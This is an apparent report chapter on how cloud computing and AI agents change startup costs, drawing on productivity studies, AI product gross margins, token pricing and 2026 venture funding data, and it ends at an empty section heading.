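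French cloud users also relied more on expensive staff. In 2016, IT specialists worked 8.9% of the hours at firms that used the cloud and 2.9% at firms that didn't. Cloud users paid their managers and engineers about €32 an hour, compared with €27 elsewhere. Much of that gap exists because cloud users were bigger. But even after controlling for size, Caldarola and Fontanelli found that firms using rented software, particularly small ones, shifted from clerical and manual workers towards IT specialists and managers. Companies that rent software may need fewer clerks, but they still need people who can connect the software to the rest of the business.

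Engineers did not get cheaper. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median software developer earned about $90,000 in 2010 and $105,000 in 2018, an increase of about a sixth, roughly in line with inflation. These figures exclude stock grants, which large technology companies used heavily to compete for staff, so they probably understate the pay that Silicon Valley startups were bidding against.

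Cheaper computing saves a startup little if most of its budget goes to engineers, even when their pay rises slowly. A hypothetical startup spends $50,000 a year on computing and $500,000 on engineers. If computing prices fall 7% a year, as Amazon's did between 2009 and 2016, and salaries rise 2% a year, then after eight years the same computing costs $28,000 and the same engineers cost $586,000. The total rises from $550,000 to $614,000. At that point, even free computing would cut the company's budget by less than 5%.

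The cost of winning customers is harder to trace. The rise in advertising prices that Chen described is to be expected, because search engines and social networks sell most of their advertising by auction. If a new customer brings a company $300 in profit, the company can afford to spend up to $300 on advertising to get one. If two companies bid, the winner might pay $80, but if ten bid, it will pay much closer to $300. Cheaper launches bring more bidders, so some of the money that founders save on servers goes to the companies that sell the advertising.

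There is less direct evidence that the cost of winning customers rose. Google reported a lower average price per click in most years of the 2010s, but this was partly because more of the clicks came from phones and YouTube videos, where adverts were cheaper. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a startup paid to reach the same kind of customer, and weak evidence against Chen. Neither Chen's argument nor Google's average shows whether a typical software company paid more for each new customer in 2020 than in 2010.

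The median seed round in Chen's figures nearly tripled between 2010 and 2016, while the price of computing was falling. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, including overheads, the 2010 round pays for fewer than two engineers for a year and the 2016 round pays for five. Startups probably spent the extra money on people and marketing, if they spent it at all. Investments of $100 million or more in a single private company went from rare in 2010 to common by 2021.

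The growth in round sizes doesn't contradict the finding that first rounds shrank after 2006. Ewens and colleagues compared the cloud industries with other industries only through 2010, and rounds can grow in every industry while those in the cloud industries stay relatively small. Bigger rounds don't prove that companies needed more money, since interest rates were very low for most of the 2010s and investors were looking for returns elsewhere. Some companies also raised large private rounds at a stage when, in earlier decades, they would have gone public.

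By about 2021, two founders could get a software product to paying customers for a few thousand dollars and several months of unpaid work. Employing 50 people would then cost them $4.85 million a year before any advertising, at the $97,000 each that Redfin's 2007 figures imply for someone on a $75,000 salary. The British and French results suggest that rented computing helped some young and small firms grow faster, which matters a lot to a startup racing its competitors. But they grew by adding people, and there is no clear evidence that this growth became cheaper.

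## AI agents doing the work of early employees

Cheap servers and subscription payroll software did little to reduce a startup's largest cost, its staff, because people still had to write the product, answer customers and find new ones. AI agents can do part of that work, so a founder who would once have hired three people can now try paying an AI company instead.

### How an agent completes a task

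*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Interactive agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, write and edit code while the programmer watches and steers. Autonomous agents complete a task on their own. Programmers who use autocomplete still do the work themselves, only faster, while those who give tasks to autonomous agents are closer to being managers.

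Suppose two founders run an invoicing tool, and a customer complains that her discounted invoices are off by a few cents. One founder assigns the problem to an AI agent.

1. The founder states the goal, which is to correct the rounding on discounted invoices and add a test for it. (A test is a small program that checks the code against a known right answer.)
2. The agent searches the code, reads the files that deal with invoices and writes a short plan.
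3. It edits a separate copy of the code, so customers see no change yet.
4. It runs the tests. One fails, because the page that calculates sales tax uses the same function.
5. It reads the error message, changes its fix and runs the tests again, repeating this until they all pass.
6. It submits a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the product.
7. The founder reads the changes, tries out an invoice, and either merges them or sends them back with comments.

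The fourth and fifth steps distinguish an agent from a chatbot that writes code for someone to paste in. Infosys' *Beyond augmentation* quotes Thomas Dohmke, then head of GitHub, as saying that GitHub's Copilot agent would "iterate on not just its own output, but the result of that output".

Code that passes its tests can still be wrong. If the founder wanted the discount taken off before tax and the agent assumed after, the agent would probably make the same mistake in both the code and the test, so the test would pass even though the invoices were wrong. Somebody who knows what customers expect has to catch this in the last step, and that takes time however fast the agent was.

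### What founders hand over

Companies have handed over more of their coding to AI than any other kind of work. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests a week in which agents wrote all the code. Unlike a new company, both have thousands of engineers to approve the code.

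Founders who can't program now build products too. In *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026), Dana Snyder, a consultant to nonprofits, describes spending six months using Replit's coding tools to build a service that plans monthly giving programmes. She knew the subject well, which seems to help. Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions succeed more often when the user has expertise in the field, though experts did only modestly better than intermediate users.

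Maor Shlomo built Base44, a tool for making apps by describing them, without any employees at first. He told Nolan that he had agents sort through user feedback for product ideas, look for confusing pages and run quality tests. He also built a customer support bot, but shut it down after two weeks because he had relied on reading the tickets himself to learn what was going wrong with the product. Even though many support questions repeat, a founder with 50 customers probably gains more from answering them than from the time a bot would save. That changes with 50,000 customers.

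For marketing, Shlomo wrote a program that monitored the code he released and turned it into daily posts about new features. The posts took a while to sound like him. Snyder gives an agent a message and a list of conference speakers to send it to. Agents are good at producing this kind of material in volume, but all of a founder's competitors can do the same, so it may win fewer customers than it would have a few years ago.

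In bookkeeping, an agent can match bank payments to invoices, sort expenses into categories and draft monthly accounts. Mistakes are harder to notice here than in code because no test fails when an expense goes into the wrong category, and the founder may first hear of the error from the tax authority. Legal paperwork carries a similar risk. An agent can draft terms of use or a contractor agreement, which was part of what Kawasaki paid $4,824 for in 2007. But a lawyer who gives bad advice can be sued and usually has insurance, while a founder who relies on an agent's contract bears the loss. It is therefore sensible to have the agent prepare the documents and an accountant or lawyer check the important ones. This would save a company some, but not all, of the $32,912 that Redfin spent on accounting.

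There is less evidence for these jobs than for programming. Demirer and colleagues list studies of customer support, law, consulting and writing, which mostly found gains of 15% to 50%, but no study of bookkeeping. Most of the estimates come from autocomplete and chatbots, so they probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. Founders' accounts of handing over whole jobs come mostly from interviews with people whose companies succeeded.

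Founders mostly still decide what to build and talk to customers themselves. J.P. Eggers, a professor at NYU's Stern School of Business, had his MBA students try to build startups from scratch with agents. He told Nolan that the agents did well on separate tasks, but nobody on the teams had the specialist knowledge to judge the results, so the students were taking them "on faith".

### Whether programmers get more done

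Programming is the only job of early employees in which AI's effect has been studied extensively. The first large trials tested autocomplete. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which a random subset of 4,867 developers received a coding assistant. It raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%, with a wide margin of error. Junior developers got most of the gain, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

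METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, got the opposite result in early 2025. It had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a range of uncertainty from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown was probably real but could have been tiny. On average, the developers' estimates of AI's effect on their time were about 40 percentage points too favourable to AI.

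This trial is still widely quoted, but the tools it tested are now nearly two years old. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less. Neither difference was statistically significant.

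Becker and colleagues think the true gain was larger, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once could no longer tell how long each task had taken.

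Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the one from the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. The gap makes sense, since people use agents for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

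The largest studies of 2026 use records of what programmers did. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot agent in the first full week of January. It used data on colleagues who had used neither tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted (range 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain didn't clearly fade. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and, as expected, found almost no effect.

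These engineers already had autocomplete and chat, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents. In weeks when engineers used the agents on five or more days, they merged 50% more pull requests than in weeks when they didn't use them at all, although they may have used agents most when the work was easy. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools, and they acknowledge that a merged pull request may have little value.

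*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 companies to compare companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. After a company adopted agents, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished tasks and projects didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent more code back for changes. Employment didn't change noticeably, and a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff is unlikely.

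Demirer and colleagues found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the year before, when fewer people had AI tools. The table shows developers' output after adopting all three generations of tools, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

| What they counted | Multiple |
|---|---|
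| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

Chen and Stratton found a 30% rise in lines of code, while Demirer and colleagues found a seventeenfold rise. Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a company that bought the tools, including people who hardly used them. Demirer and colleagues counted individuals from the week they adopted a tool, which may also be when they started something new. The two estimates of the rise in finished software are much closer, at no more than 12% and about 30% respectively.

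Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing with a measure called the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily one input can stand in for another. Zero means not at all. They estimate 0.25 between what the AI produces and the human work that follows it. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, that gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the code and people do the same amount of reviewing and deciding, output rises by 21%. With ten times the code, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited code wouldn't raise it further. But if people could also do 50% more reviewing and deciding, output would rise by 89% with ten times the code. Agents that need less checking would therefore help much more than agents that write faster.

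It is uncertain how far this applies to startups. The companies in Chen and Stratton's data had about 1,000 workers each, and some of their delay probably came from waiting for a colleague to review the code. A solo founder avoids that wait but has nobody else to catch mistakes. Data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks engineering teams, suggest that there are more mistakes to catch. According to *Vibe Coding*, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request both grew several times faster than individual output.

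The figures from AI companies are larger. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies a researcher gets at least twice as much done, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) should provide better evidence on who benefits. The trial randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company, including some who couldn't program, to strong or weaker AI. Those who could program could also be assigned to no AI. The trial's August registration describes the design but reports no results.

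### Three hires or a set of agents

Suppose a founder needs two engineers and one person for support and marketing. The founder can hire all three, or use AI agents and review their work. The comparison below covers one year under these assumptions.

- Each engineer costs $150,000 a year including overheads, and the third hire costs $100,000.
- An hour of the founder's time is worth $75, which is what the engineer costs for 2,000 hours a year. METR's two rates of pay, $50 and $150, lie on either side of it.
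- The founder works 50 weeks and spends ten hours a week managing the hires.
- Coding agents cost $50,000 a year. Bennett and colleagues allowed each participant $100 of AI credit for every three and a half hours, and two such blocks a day for 250 days come to that sum. Agents for support and marketing cost another $10,000.
- The agents finish 40 pieces of work a week, and the founder takes half an hour to review each one.
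- The agents get as much done as the three hires would have.

| | Three hires | Agents | Agents, if review takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries and overheads | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Model fees | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Founder's hours a week, managing or reviewing | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Cost of those hours | $37,500 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $437,500 | $135,000 | $210,000 |

Agents cost about 70% less than employees, and still about half as much if each piece of work takes an hour to review instead of half an hour. But in that slower case, shown in the last column, the founder spends 40 hours a week reviewing the agents' work and has no time left to talk to customers. The founder would probably hire one engineer back to share the reviewing. The total would then be $285,000, made up of $150,000 in salary, $60,000 in fees and $75,000 for the founder's remaining 20 hours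 a week. Slower review would therefore cut the saving by about half, from $302,500 to $152,500.

Model fees matter less unless they are far higher than assumed. They would have to reach about $30,000 a month, or $24,000 with slow review, before the agents cost as much as the hires. Nolan reports that monthly bills at lean startups can run into the hundreds of thousands of dollars, especially when agents run nonstop. (Companies that sell AI products also pay for the models their customers use, which is a separate cost.) Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, in early 2026, so $50,000 bought ten billion tokens. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that the heaviest user at Meta went through 281 billion in a month, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at that price.

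The last assumption, that the agents get as much done as three people, is the most likely to be wrong. If agents raised a founder's finished output by only the 30% that Demirer and colleagues measured, they would replace about a third of one engineer. That is worth $45,000, less than the fees.

But the measured average includes older tools and people who used them casually. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how long the daily output of 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken someone without AI. To do the work of two engineers as well as their own, a founder would need to produce about 24 hours' worth of work in a day. Contributors reached that level on 0.7% of their working days in the third quarter of 2025 and on 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026, when they produced at least 12 hours' worth on a quarter of days. These estimates probably overstate the time saved,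 and the contributors are likely to be among the best users of agents anywhere. Even for them, doing three people's work in a day was still unusual in mid-2026.

The table also favors the agents by assuming that the hires use no AI tools. Three employees with their own agents would cost more in fees and get more done. On the other hand, the table favors the employees by leaving out the cost of recruiting, the months before a new employee is fully useful, and the shares that early employees usually receive. A founder can also switch off an agent the day money runs short, much as founders could with rented servers.

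### Building tools instead of subscribing

If agents can write a startup's product, they can also write its internal software. Early in 2026 many investors concluded that companies would build their own tools and cancel their SaaS subscriptions, a prospect nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse". The main US software index fell by more than 26% between late January and its April low, according to 虎嗅's *2026软件行业K 型分化* (2026). The fall was broad, as an equally weighted index of 153 business software companies had dropped 23.8% by 10 April (钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026)).

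US software shares had reached new highs for the year by October, as expected earnings rose and fears of AI eased (Sunil 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*). *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques 2026) dismissed the earlier fall as a misguided panic. *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong* (Selland 2026) argued that investors had been early rather than mistaken. Selland expects people to drop personal productivity tools first, because one person can make that decision and leaving is easy. Large systems that hold a company's records would be replaced more slowly, one task at a time.

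Share prices reflect what investors expect, and neither the fall nor the recovery shows how many customers cancelled. They are even weaker evidence about startups, because the big listed companies sell mainly to large organisations. Tailwind's loss of revenue is better evidence of what a founder might do, since an AI assistant can write the page components that Tailwind sells.

A small startup doesn't save much by cancelling a software subscription and building a replacement with an AI agent. Suppose a team of three pays $25 per person a month for a customer records tool, or $900 a year. A founder builds a replacement with an agent in ten hours, for $750 of time and $100 in fees, then spends two hours a month maintaining it. At $75 an hour, the upkeep comes to $1,800 a year, twice the price of the subscription. A company of 50 people would pay $15,000 a year for the same subscription, so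 it could spend ten hours a month on upkeep and still save $6,000 a year. Building would save the small team money only if upkeep took less than an hour a month, which might be realistic for a simple tool that an agent also maintains.

Cheaper code makes even less difference when most of the cost is upkeep. In the earlier example of card payments, building a system saved money only above about 182,000 sales a year, because security checks and maintenance cost $100,000 annually. If an agent wrote the system for free, the company would recover its investment sooner, but the threshold wouldn't change. It would fall to 91,000 only if agents also halved the upkeep, and an agent can't sign off the company's compliance with the card industry's rules.

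Evidence on how much maintenance AI-written code needs is mixed. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites research that found 63% more "code smells" (signs of poor design that make later changes harder) in AI-written code than in human code. It also cites several studies that found more security holes. But *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with 151 professional developers in which those using AI finished about 31% faster. When other developers later extended the code without AI, they took about as long and did about as well as those extending code written by hand. The experiment covered only one round of changes, whereas a startup maintains its tools for years.

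Customers also pay software companies for things other than code. 虎嗅 lists data, access controls, connections to other systems, compliance and somebody to hold responsible. If a home-made customer database leaks, the founder has to explain it to the customers. Shares in security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks at least doubled in 2026, among the biggest gains for software shares. That fits the argument that AI makes security more valuable, although large companies buy most of these firms' products.

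Companies that sell to startups advise them to both build and buy. In Stripe's *Inside the AI economy* (2026), Maia Josebachvili, who runs its sales to AI companies, told founders to build whatever sets them apart and buy the rest. Guillermo Rauch, founder of the hosting company Vercel, said at the same event that showing customers their usage and costs in real time took a lot of work without setting his product apart, and that he was glad Stripe existed. Both companies sell what they were advising people to buy. Still, their advice makes sense for a very small team, because its subscriptions are cheap and its founder has little spare time.

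## What AI adds to a young company's costs

Investors call a company AI-native if its product depends on AI models to work. Such companies have a running cost that earlier software startups mostly avoided. A founder who uses agents to write an invoicing tool can stop paying the model company once the tool is finished. But if the tool itself uses a model, for instance to read photographs of receipts, the founder's company pays the model company every time a customer uploads one.

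### Paying for each request

Ordinary software is expensive to write and costs almost nothing to serve to one more user. Suppose 1,000 customers each pay $20 a month for a tool that runs on $1,000 of rented servers. The company keeps 95% of its revenue after paying to serve them. If it can take on another 1,000 customers without renting more machines, it keeps 97.5%. This percentage is the gross margin:

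gross margin = (revenue − cost of serving customers) / revenue

It leaves out programmers' wages, rent and advertising, so a company with a high gross margin can still lose money.

A company whose product runs on a supplier's AI model pays for the tokens in each request, so two customers with the same subscription can cost it very different amounts to serve.

| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
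| Monthly subscription | $20 | $20 |
| Model time | $4 | $25 |
| Left over | $16 | −$5 |
| Gross margin | 80% | −25% |

If 100 of 1,000 subscribers are heavy users, the model bill is $6,100 on revenue of $20,000, for a gross margin of 69.5%. The heavy users account for 41% of the bill. Growing to 10,000 subscribers with the same mix does not change the margin.

Heavy use is also harder to predict than it used to be, because an agent can keep working while the customer is away. The *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, describes a company that budgeted ten cents for each run of an automated task. The cost rose above $1.50 as the agents retried and corrected themselves. A subscriber who ran that task 40 times a month would cost the company over $60 instead of the budgeted $4.

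Low margins make it harder to pay for growth. Nicolo (2026) argues in *Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software* that software companies could spend heavily on winning customers because each one cost almost nothing to serve afterwards. If a company spends $300 to win a $20-a-month subscriber, it earns the money back in 19 months at a gross margin of 80% and in 28 months at 53%. This raises the cost of scaling, but the cost of launching barely changes, since 100 test users who each use $25 of model time a month for three months cost $7,500 in total.

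### How large the gap is

Nicolo, writing on a personal blog, puts the normal gross margin for software at 75% to 85%, which is also the range investors usually quote for SaaS companies. AI products have lower gross margins.

| Year | Average gross margin on AI products |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 41% |
| 2025 | 45% |
| 2026 (projected) | 53% |
| 2027 (projected) | 59% |

The figures from 2025 onwards come from ICONIQ. SaaStr, a publication for software executives, took the 2024 figure from an earlier edition of the survey. On $1 million of revenue, a 53% margin leaves $270,000 less than an 80% margin, a difference that would pay for nearly two engineers.

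The survey covers about 305 executives at software companies building AI products. Many work at established firms, so a startup's margin could be quite different. Two of the four numbers are forecasts by people with reason to be optimistic. *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026) uses a lower margin of 40% for AI applications to calculate how the industry divides its profits.

I would expect margins to keep improving, but growth alone won't do it.

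In ICONIQ's earlier edition, model fees rose from 20% to 23% of spending as products grew, while the share spent on staff fell. Most of the gains so far came from cheaper models and from sending easy requests to them. The companies surveyed use 3.3 models on average.

The share of companies that charge by use also rose from 35% to 42% in six months, and SaaStr (2026) reports that only 15% of those companies absorb the whole model bill. If the $20 plan included $10 of model time and the customer paid for the rest at cost, the heavy user's bill would be $35 and the company would make $10 instead of losing $5. Its gross margin on that customer would still be only 29%, so a business can be sound even with a poor margin.

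### Cheaper tokens, and more of them

The price of an AI model of a given quality has fallen much faster than cloud prices did. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020. By early 2026 a comparable or better model cost $0.10, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The price fell 600-fold, or about two-thirds a year, compared with 7% a year for Amazon's rented machines between 2009 and 2016. Prices of flagship models have not fallen in the same way, because their makers charge a large premium for those that reason at length.

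A startup gets the full benefit only if its customers are happy with an old level of quality. If a competitor offers the newest model, the startup may have to pay for it too.

Businesses' average price per token also fell sharply during 2026. Customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending, paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). The price fell partly because suppliers cut prices, including a cut of 80% on an OpenAI model, and partly because customers moved to cheaper models. A second index, from Silicon Data, fell 54% from its May peak, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). Agents also lowered the average price, because they reread the same material many times and suppliers charge less for text they have stored.

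These indexes measure the average price buyers pay, so they fall when buyers switch to a cheaper, worse model. Byrne and colleagues' cloud index held quality constant, so it is a better guide to what one company saves by continuing to use the same service.

Spending has not fallen with prices. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that the average price dropped 21% in a month while AI spending rose 1.65%. If the two figures cover the same month and most of the spending is on tokens, businesses used nearly 30% more of them. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that demand responds weakly to price overall, but that people use very cheap models for far more tasks. A subscriber who costs a startup $4 now may therefore still cost $4 next year, but the product will do more for that money.

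Prices could also rise. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that suppliers with spare capacity have been selling below cost to win customers, which they can't do forever. Tunguz expects the computing power behind the models to become more expensive.

Most companies' AI bills are small for now. In Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* (2026), the median business spent $2,246 a month on tokens and the average was $140,842, so a few very heavy buyers account for most of the spending.

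### When the supplier changes its terms

A startup with a 53% margin spends $9.40 to serve a subscriber who pays $20. If all of that goes to model time and the supplier raises its price by half, the cost rises to $14.10 and the margin falls to about 30%. The same increase would reduce an 80% margin to 70%.

Suppliers can also change what a customer gets for the same price. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting people use its flat monthly subscriptions to run outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, and charged them per token instead. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Anthropic had the same problem with its heavy users as the startup has with its $25 subscriber, but anyone who had built a product that relied on flat-rate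 access had to find a new way to pay for it.

Leaving a model supplier is usually easier than leaving a cloud provider. Kharazian told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move between suppliers when a new model comes out. A startup has to retest its product on the new model, but it does not have to rewrite a database. Competition also helps. SpaceX's AI division had signed up 6.3% of Ramp's customers by October, up 2.2 points from a month earlier.

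A supplier that starts selling the same product is harder to deal with. Suppose running the model costs the supplier 60% of what it charges. A heavy user who costs the startup $25 would cost the supplier $15, so the supplier can profit from a $20 subscription on which the startup would lose money. By Tunguz's figures, applications earn 40% of the AI industry's gross profit and model suppliers earn 24%, and a company that does both can earn both kinds of profit.

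Cursor, a code editor, relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its $20 plan included 500 fast requests until June 2025, when it switched to $20 worth of model usage. Cursor had to apologise and offer refunds after customers ran up unexpected charges. By then, both suppliers were selling their own coding agents. In 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with the model developer xAI, announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). The price suggests that dependence on suppliers need not ruin a startup, although Cursor dealt with that dependence by agreeing to join a model developer.

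Coding was also the most attractive market to enter, since engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Suppliers have less reason to build software for tasks such as dental insurance claims. ICONIQ found that 43% of the companies it surveyed were making products for a particular industry, and thinks these are harder to displace. ICONIQ invests in software companies, so it has a financial interest in this view.

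### Where the money went in 2026

American startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 44% more than in any previous full year, and 82.7% of it went to AI companies (National Venture Capital Association, 2026). AI's share was lower worldwide, at 64% of the $159 billion raised in the third quarter (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026).

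SVB's *State of the Markets* (2026) estimates that two in five "AI" companies exaggerate their use of AI. This matters a good deal for counts of AI startups but much less for dollar totals, because most of the money went to a few companies that are clearly AI companies.

In the first quarter, five companies raised $195.6 billion by PitchBook-NVCA's count, or 73% of the US total. Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026) names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks. The first three train large models, which takes sums that no ordinary software company needs. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's filing for its first public share sale shows that it had raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. It still had $131 billion in hand, so even here the funding rounds reflect planned spending more than past spending.

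A startup that builds on these models pays for training only through the price of its tokens, much like the founders who rented Amazon's servers instead of building a data centre. The billions raised by OpenAI are a poor guide to the cost of the startup's launch.

Outside the largest rounds, the US venture market looks fairly ordinary. Rounds under $100 million raised about $94 billion in 2024 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, by PitchBook-NVCA's figures, which is a slightly faster pace. Their share of US venture money fell from 43.8% to 12.5% over that period because the largest rounds grew so much.

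### Whether large rounds mean high costs

Walker (2026), in *Rising Valuations but Fewer Startup Rounds in 2026*, found that median valuations at the seed stage and at Series A, the round after it, had never been higher among companies on Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups. The number of rounds fell, whereas in earlier booms it had risen along with valuations.

The same thing happened before the seed stage, where investors usually sign agreements that turn into shares later. Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026) reports $3.19 billion raised across about 11,500 agreements in the second quarter, compared with $3.22 billion across 14,825 a year earlier. The average agreement grew from about $217,000 to $277,000.

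By contrast, PitchBook-NVCA estimates that there were 5,674 first-ever venture rounds in the first half of 2026, on course for a record of more than 10,000 in the year. Both sources may be right. Carta's data covers only its own customers, and one startup can sign separate agreements with a dozen investors, so fewer agreements need not mean fewer startups. PitchBook-NVCA's estimate includes an allowance for deals it has yet to record, which could turn out too high. Neither source is enough to conclude that fewer people are getting funded.

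The median seed round fell from $3.5 million in 2025 to $3.0 million in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA, though it should have grown if starting a company had become more expensive. The median Series A rose from $14.0 million to $19.4 million over the same period. Founders were raising about the same amount to start and giving up less of the company for it. In Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data* (2026), the median startup was worth $20 million after its seed round and the top 5% were worth $80 million. A $3 million investment buys 15% of a company worth $20 million and less than 4% of one worth $80 million. The $60 million difference reflects what investors think the companies will become, not what they cost to launch.

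AI companies were also valued more highly than others at the same stage. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports Series A valuations of about $300 million for model developers and $55 million for startups outside AI.

Large funds also push startups toward bigger rounds. Funds of $500 million or more took 78.1% of the money that US venture firms raised in the first nine months of the year. A $1 billion fund that backs 25 companies has to put an average of $40 million into each, regardless of how much a seed-stage startup needs. Huxiu reports that cloud companies tie their investments to long contracts for their own services, so in some of the biggest rounds, part of the money returns to the investor.

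Competition among investors explains early valuations better than costs do, but the evidence for later rounds is more mixed. Many AI companies sell below cost to grow, and a startup that loses $5 a month on each of 100,000 subscribers needs $6 million a year to cover the loss. A high valuation can also increase spending. PitchBook-NVCA warns that companies that raised money at high valuations must show fast growth or accept a lower valuation next time, and companies usually grow fast by hiring more people and buying more advertising.

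## Team size, output and capital in startups that use AI

Investors may be willing to give a startup more money than it needs, so a large funding round doesn't show that the startup needs that much. Researchers can better estimate how much money startups need by measuring their team size, their output and the funding they ask for once they use AI.

### Knowing where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes a field experiment with 515 startups in the AI Founder Sprint, an online accelerator at the business school INSEAD. The median startup had four people, and about half had already launched a product. Every startup got roughly $25,000 in AI credits and software from suppliers such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, three hours of technical training a week, and the chance to pitch to investors.

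The researchers randomly assigned 255 startups to a weekly one-hour workshop on how other young companies had reorganised their work around AI. The other 260 spent that hour on standard advice for founders, such as how to test a business idea. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes four of the companies the first group studied.

- Gamma makes presentation software. It uses AI to spot patterns in how customers use the product and to generate new versions, so one product manager can release features that used to need a whole team.
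- Ryz Labs gives one written description of a product to several AI coding tools at once. It tests the best result with users and rebuilds it during the call.
- FazeShift collects payments that businesses are owed. Clerks used to copy data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites, and AI now runs the whole sequence, leaving people to handle the exceptions.
- Ranger tests other companies' software. Its founder sold the service by hand from the first day, automated the routine steps later and put off raising money.

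Every startup in the experiment had AI, so it tests what founders gain from knowing where to use AI, not what they gain from having it. In *Import AI 452*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) presented the result as evidence that startups that adopt AI beat those that don't, but the startups that got standard advice were using AI too.

| By the end of the programme | Standard advice | AI case studies |
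|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI found, per startup | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Tasks completed (standard advice = 100) | 100 | 112 |
| Startups that won paying customers | about 61% | about 72% |
| Revenue (standard advice = 100) | 100 | 190 |
| Outside capital that founders wanted | about $560,000 | about $340,000 |

The rows for customers and capital are calculated from the differences the researchers reported. The extra tasks were nearly all internal, such as building the product or a financial model. Founders in the case-study group did no more selling and met no more investors than the others. One of them told the researchers that a few hours with AI could "produce what previously cost $1,000 from an outsourced dev team".

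The researchers also estimate that each extra use of AI raised revenue by about 26%. Over 2.7 extra uses, that compounds to 1.87 times, so the estimate restates the main result and isn't separate evidence. The estimate also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by leading founders to more uses of AI. That is doubtful, because a founder who copies the Ranger case and starts selling by hand will earn money early without any AI.

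### How far a few startups drove the revenue result

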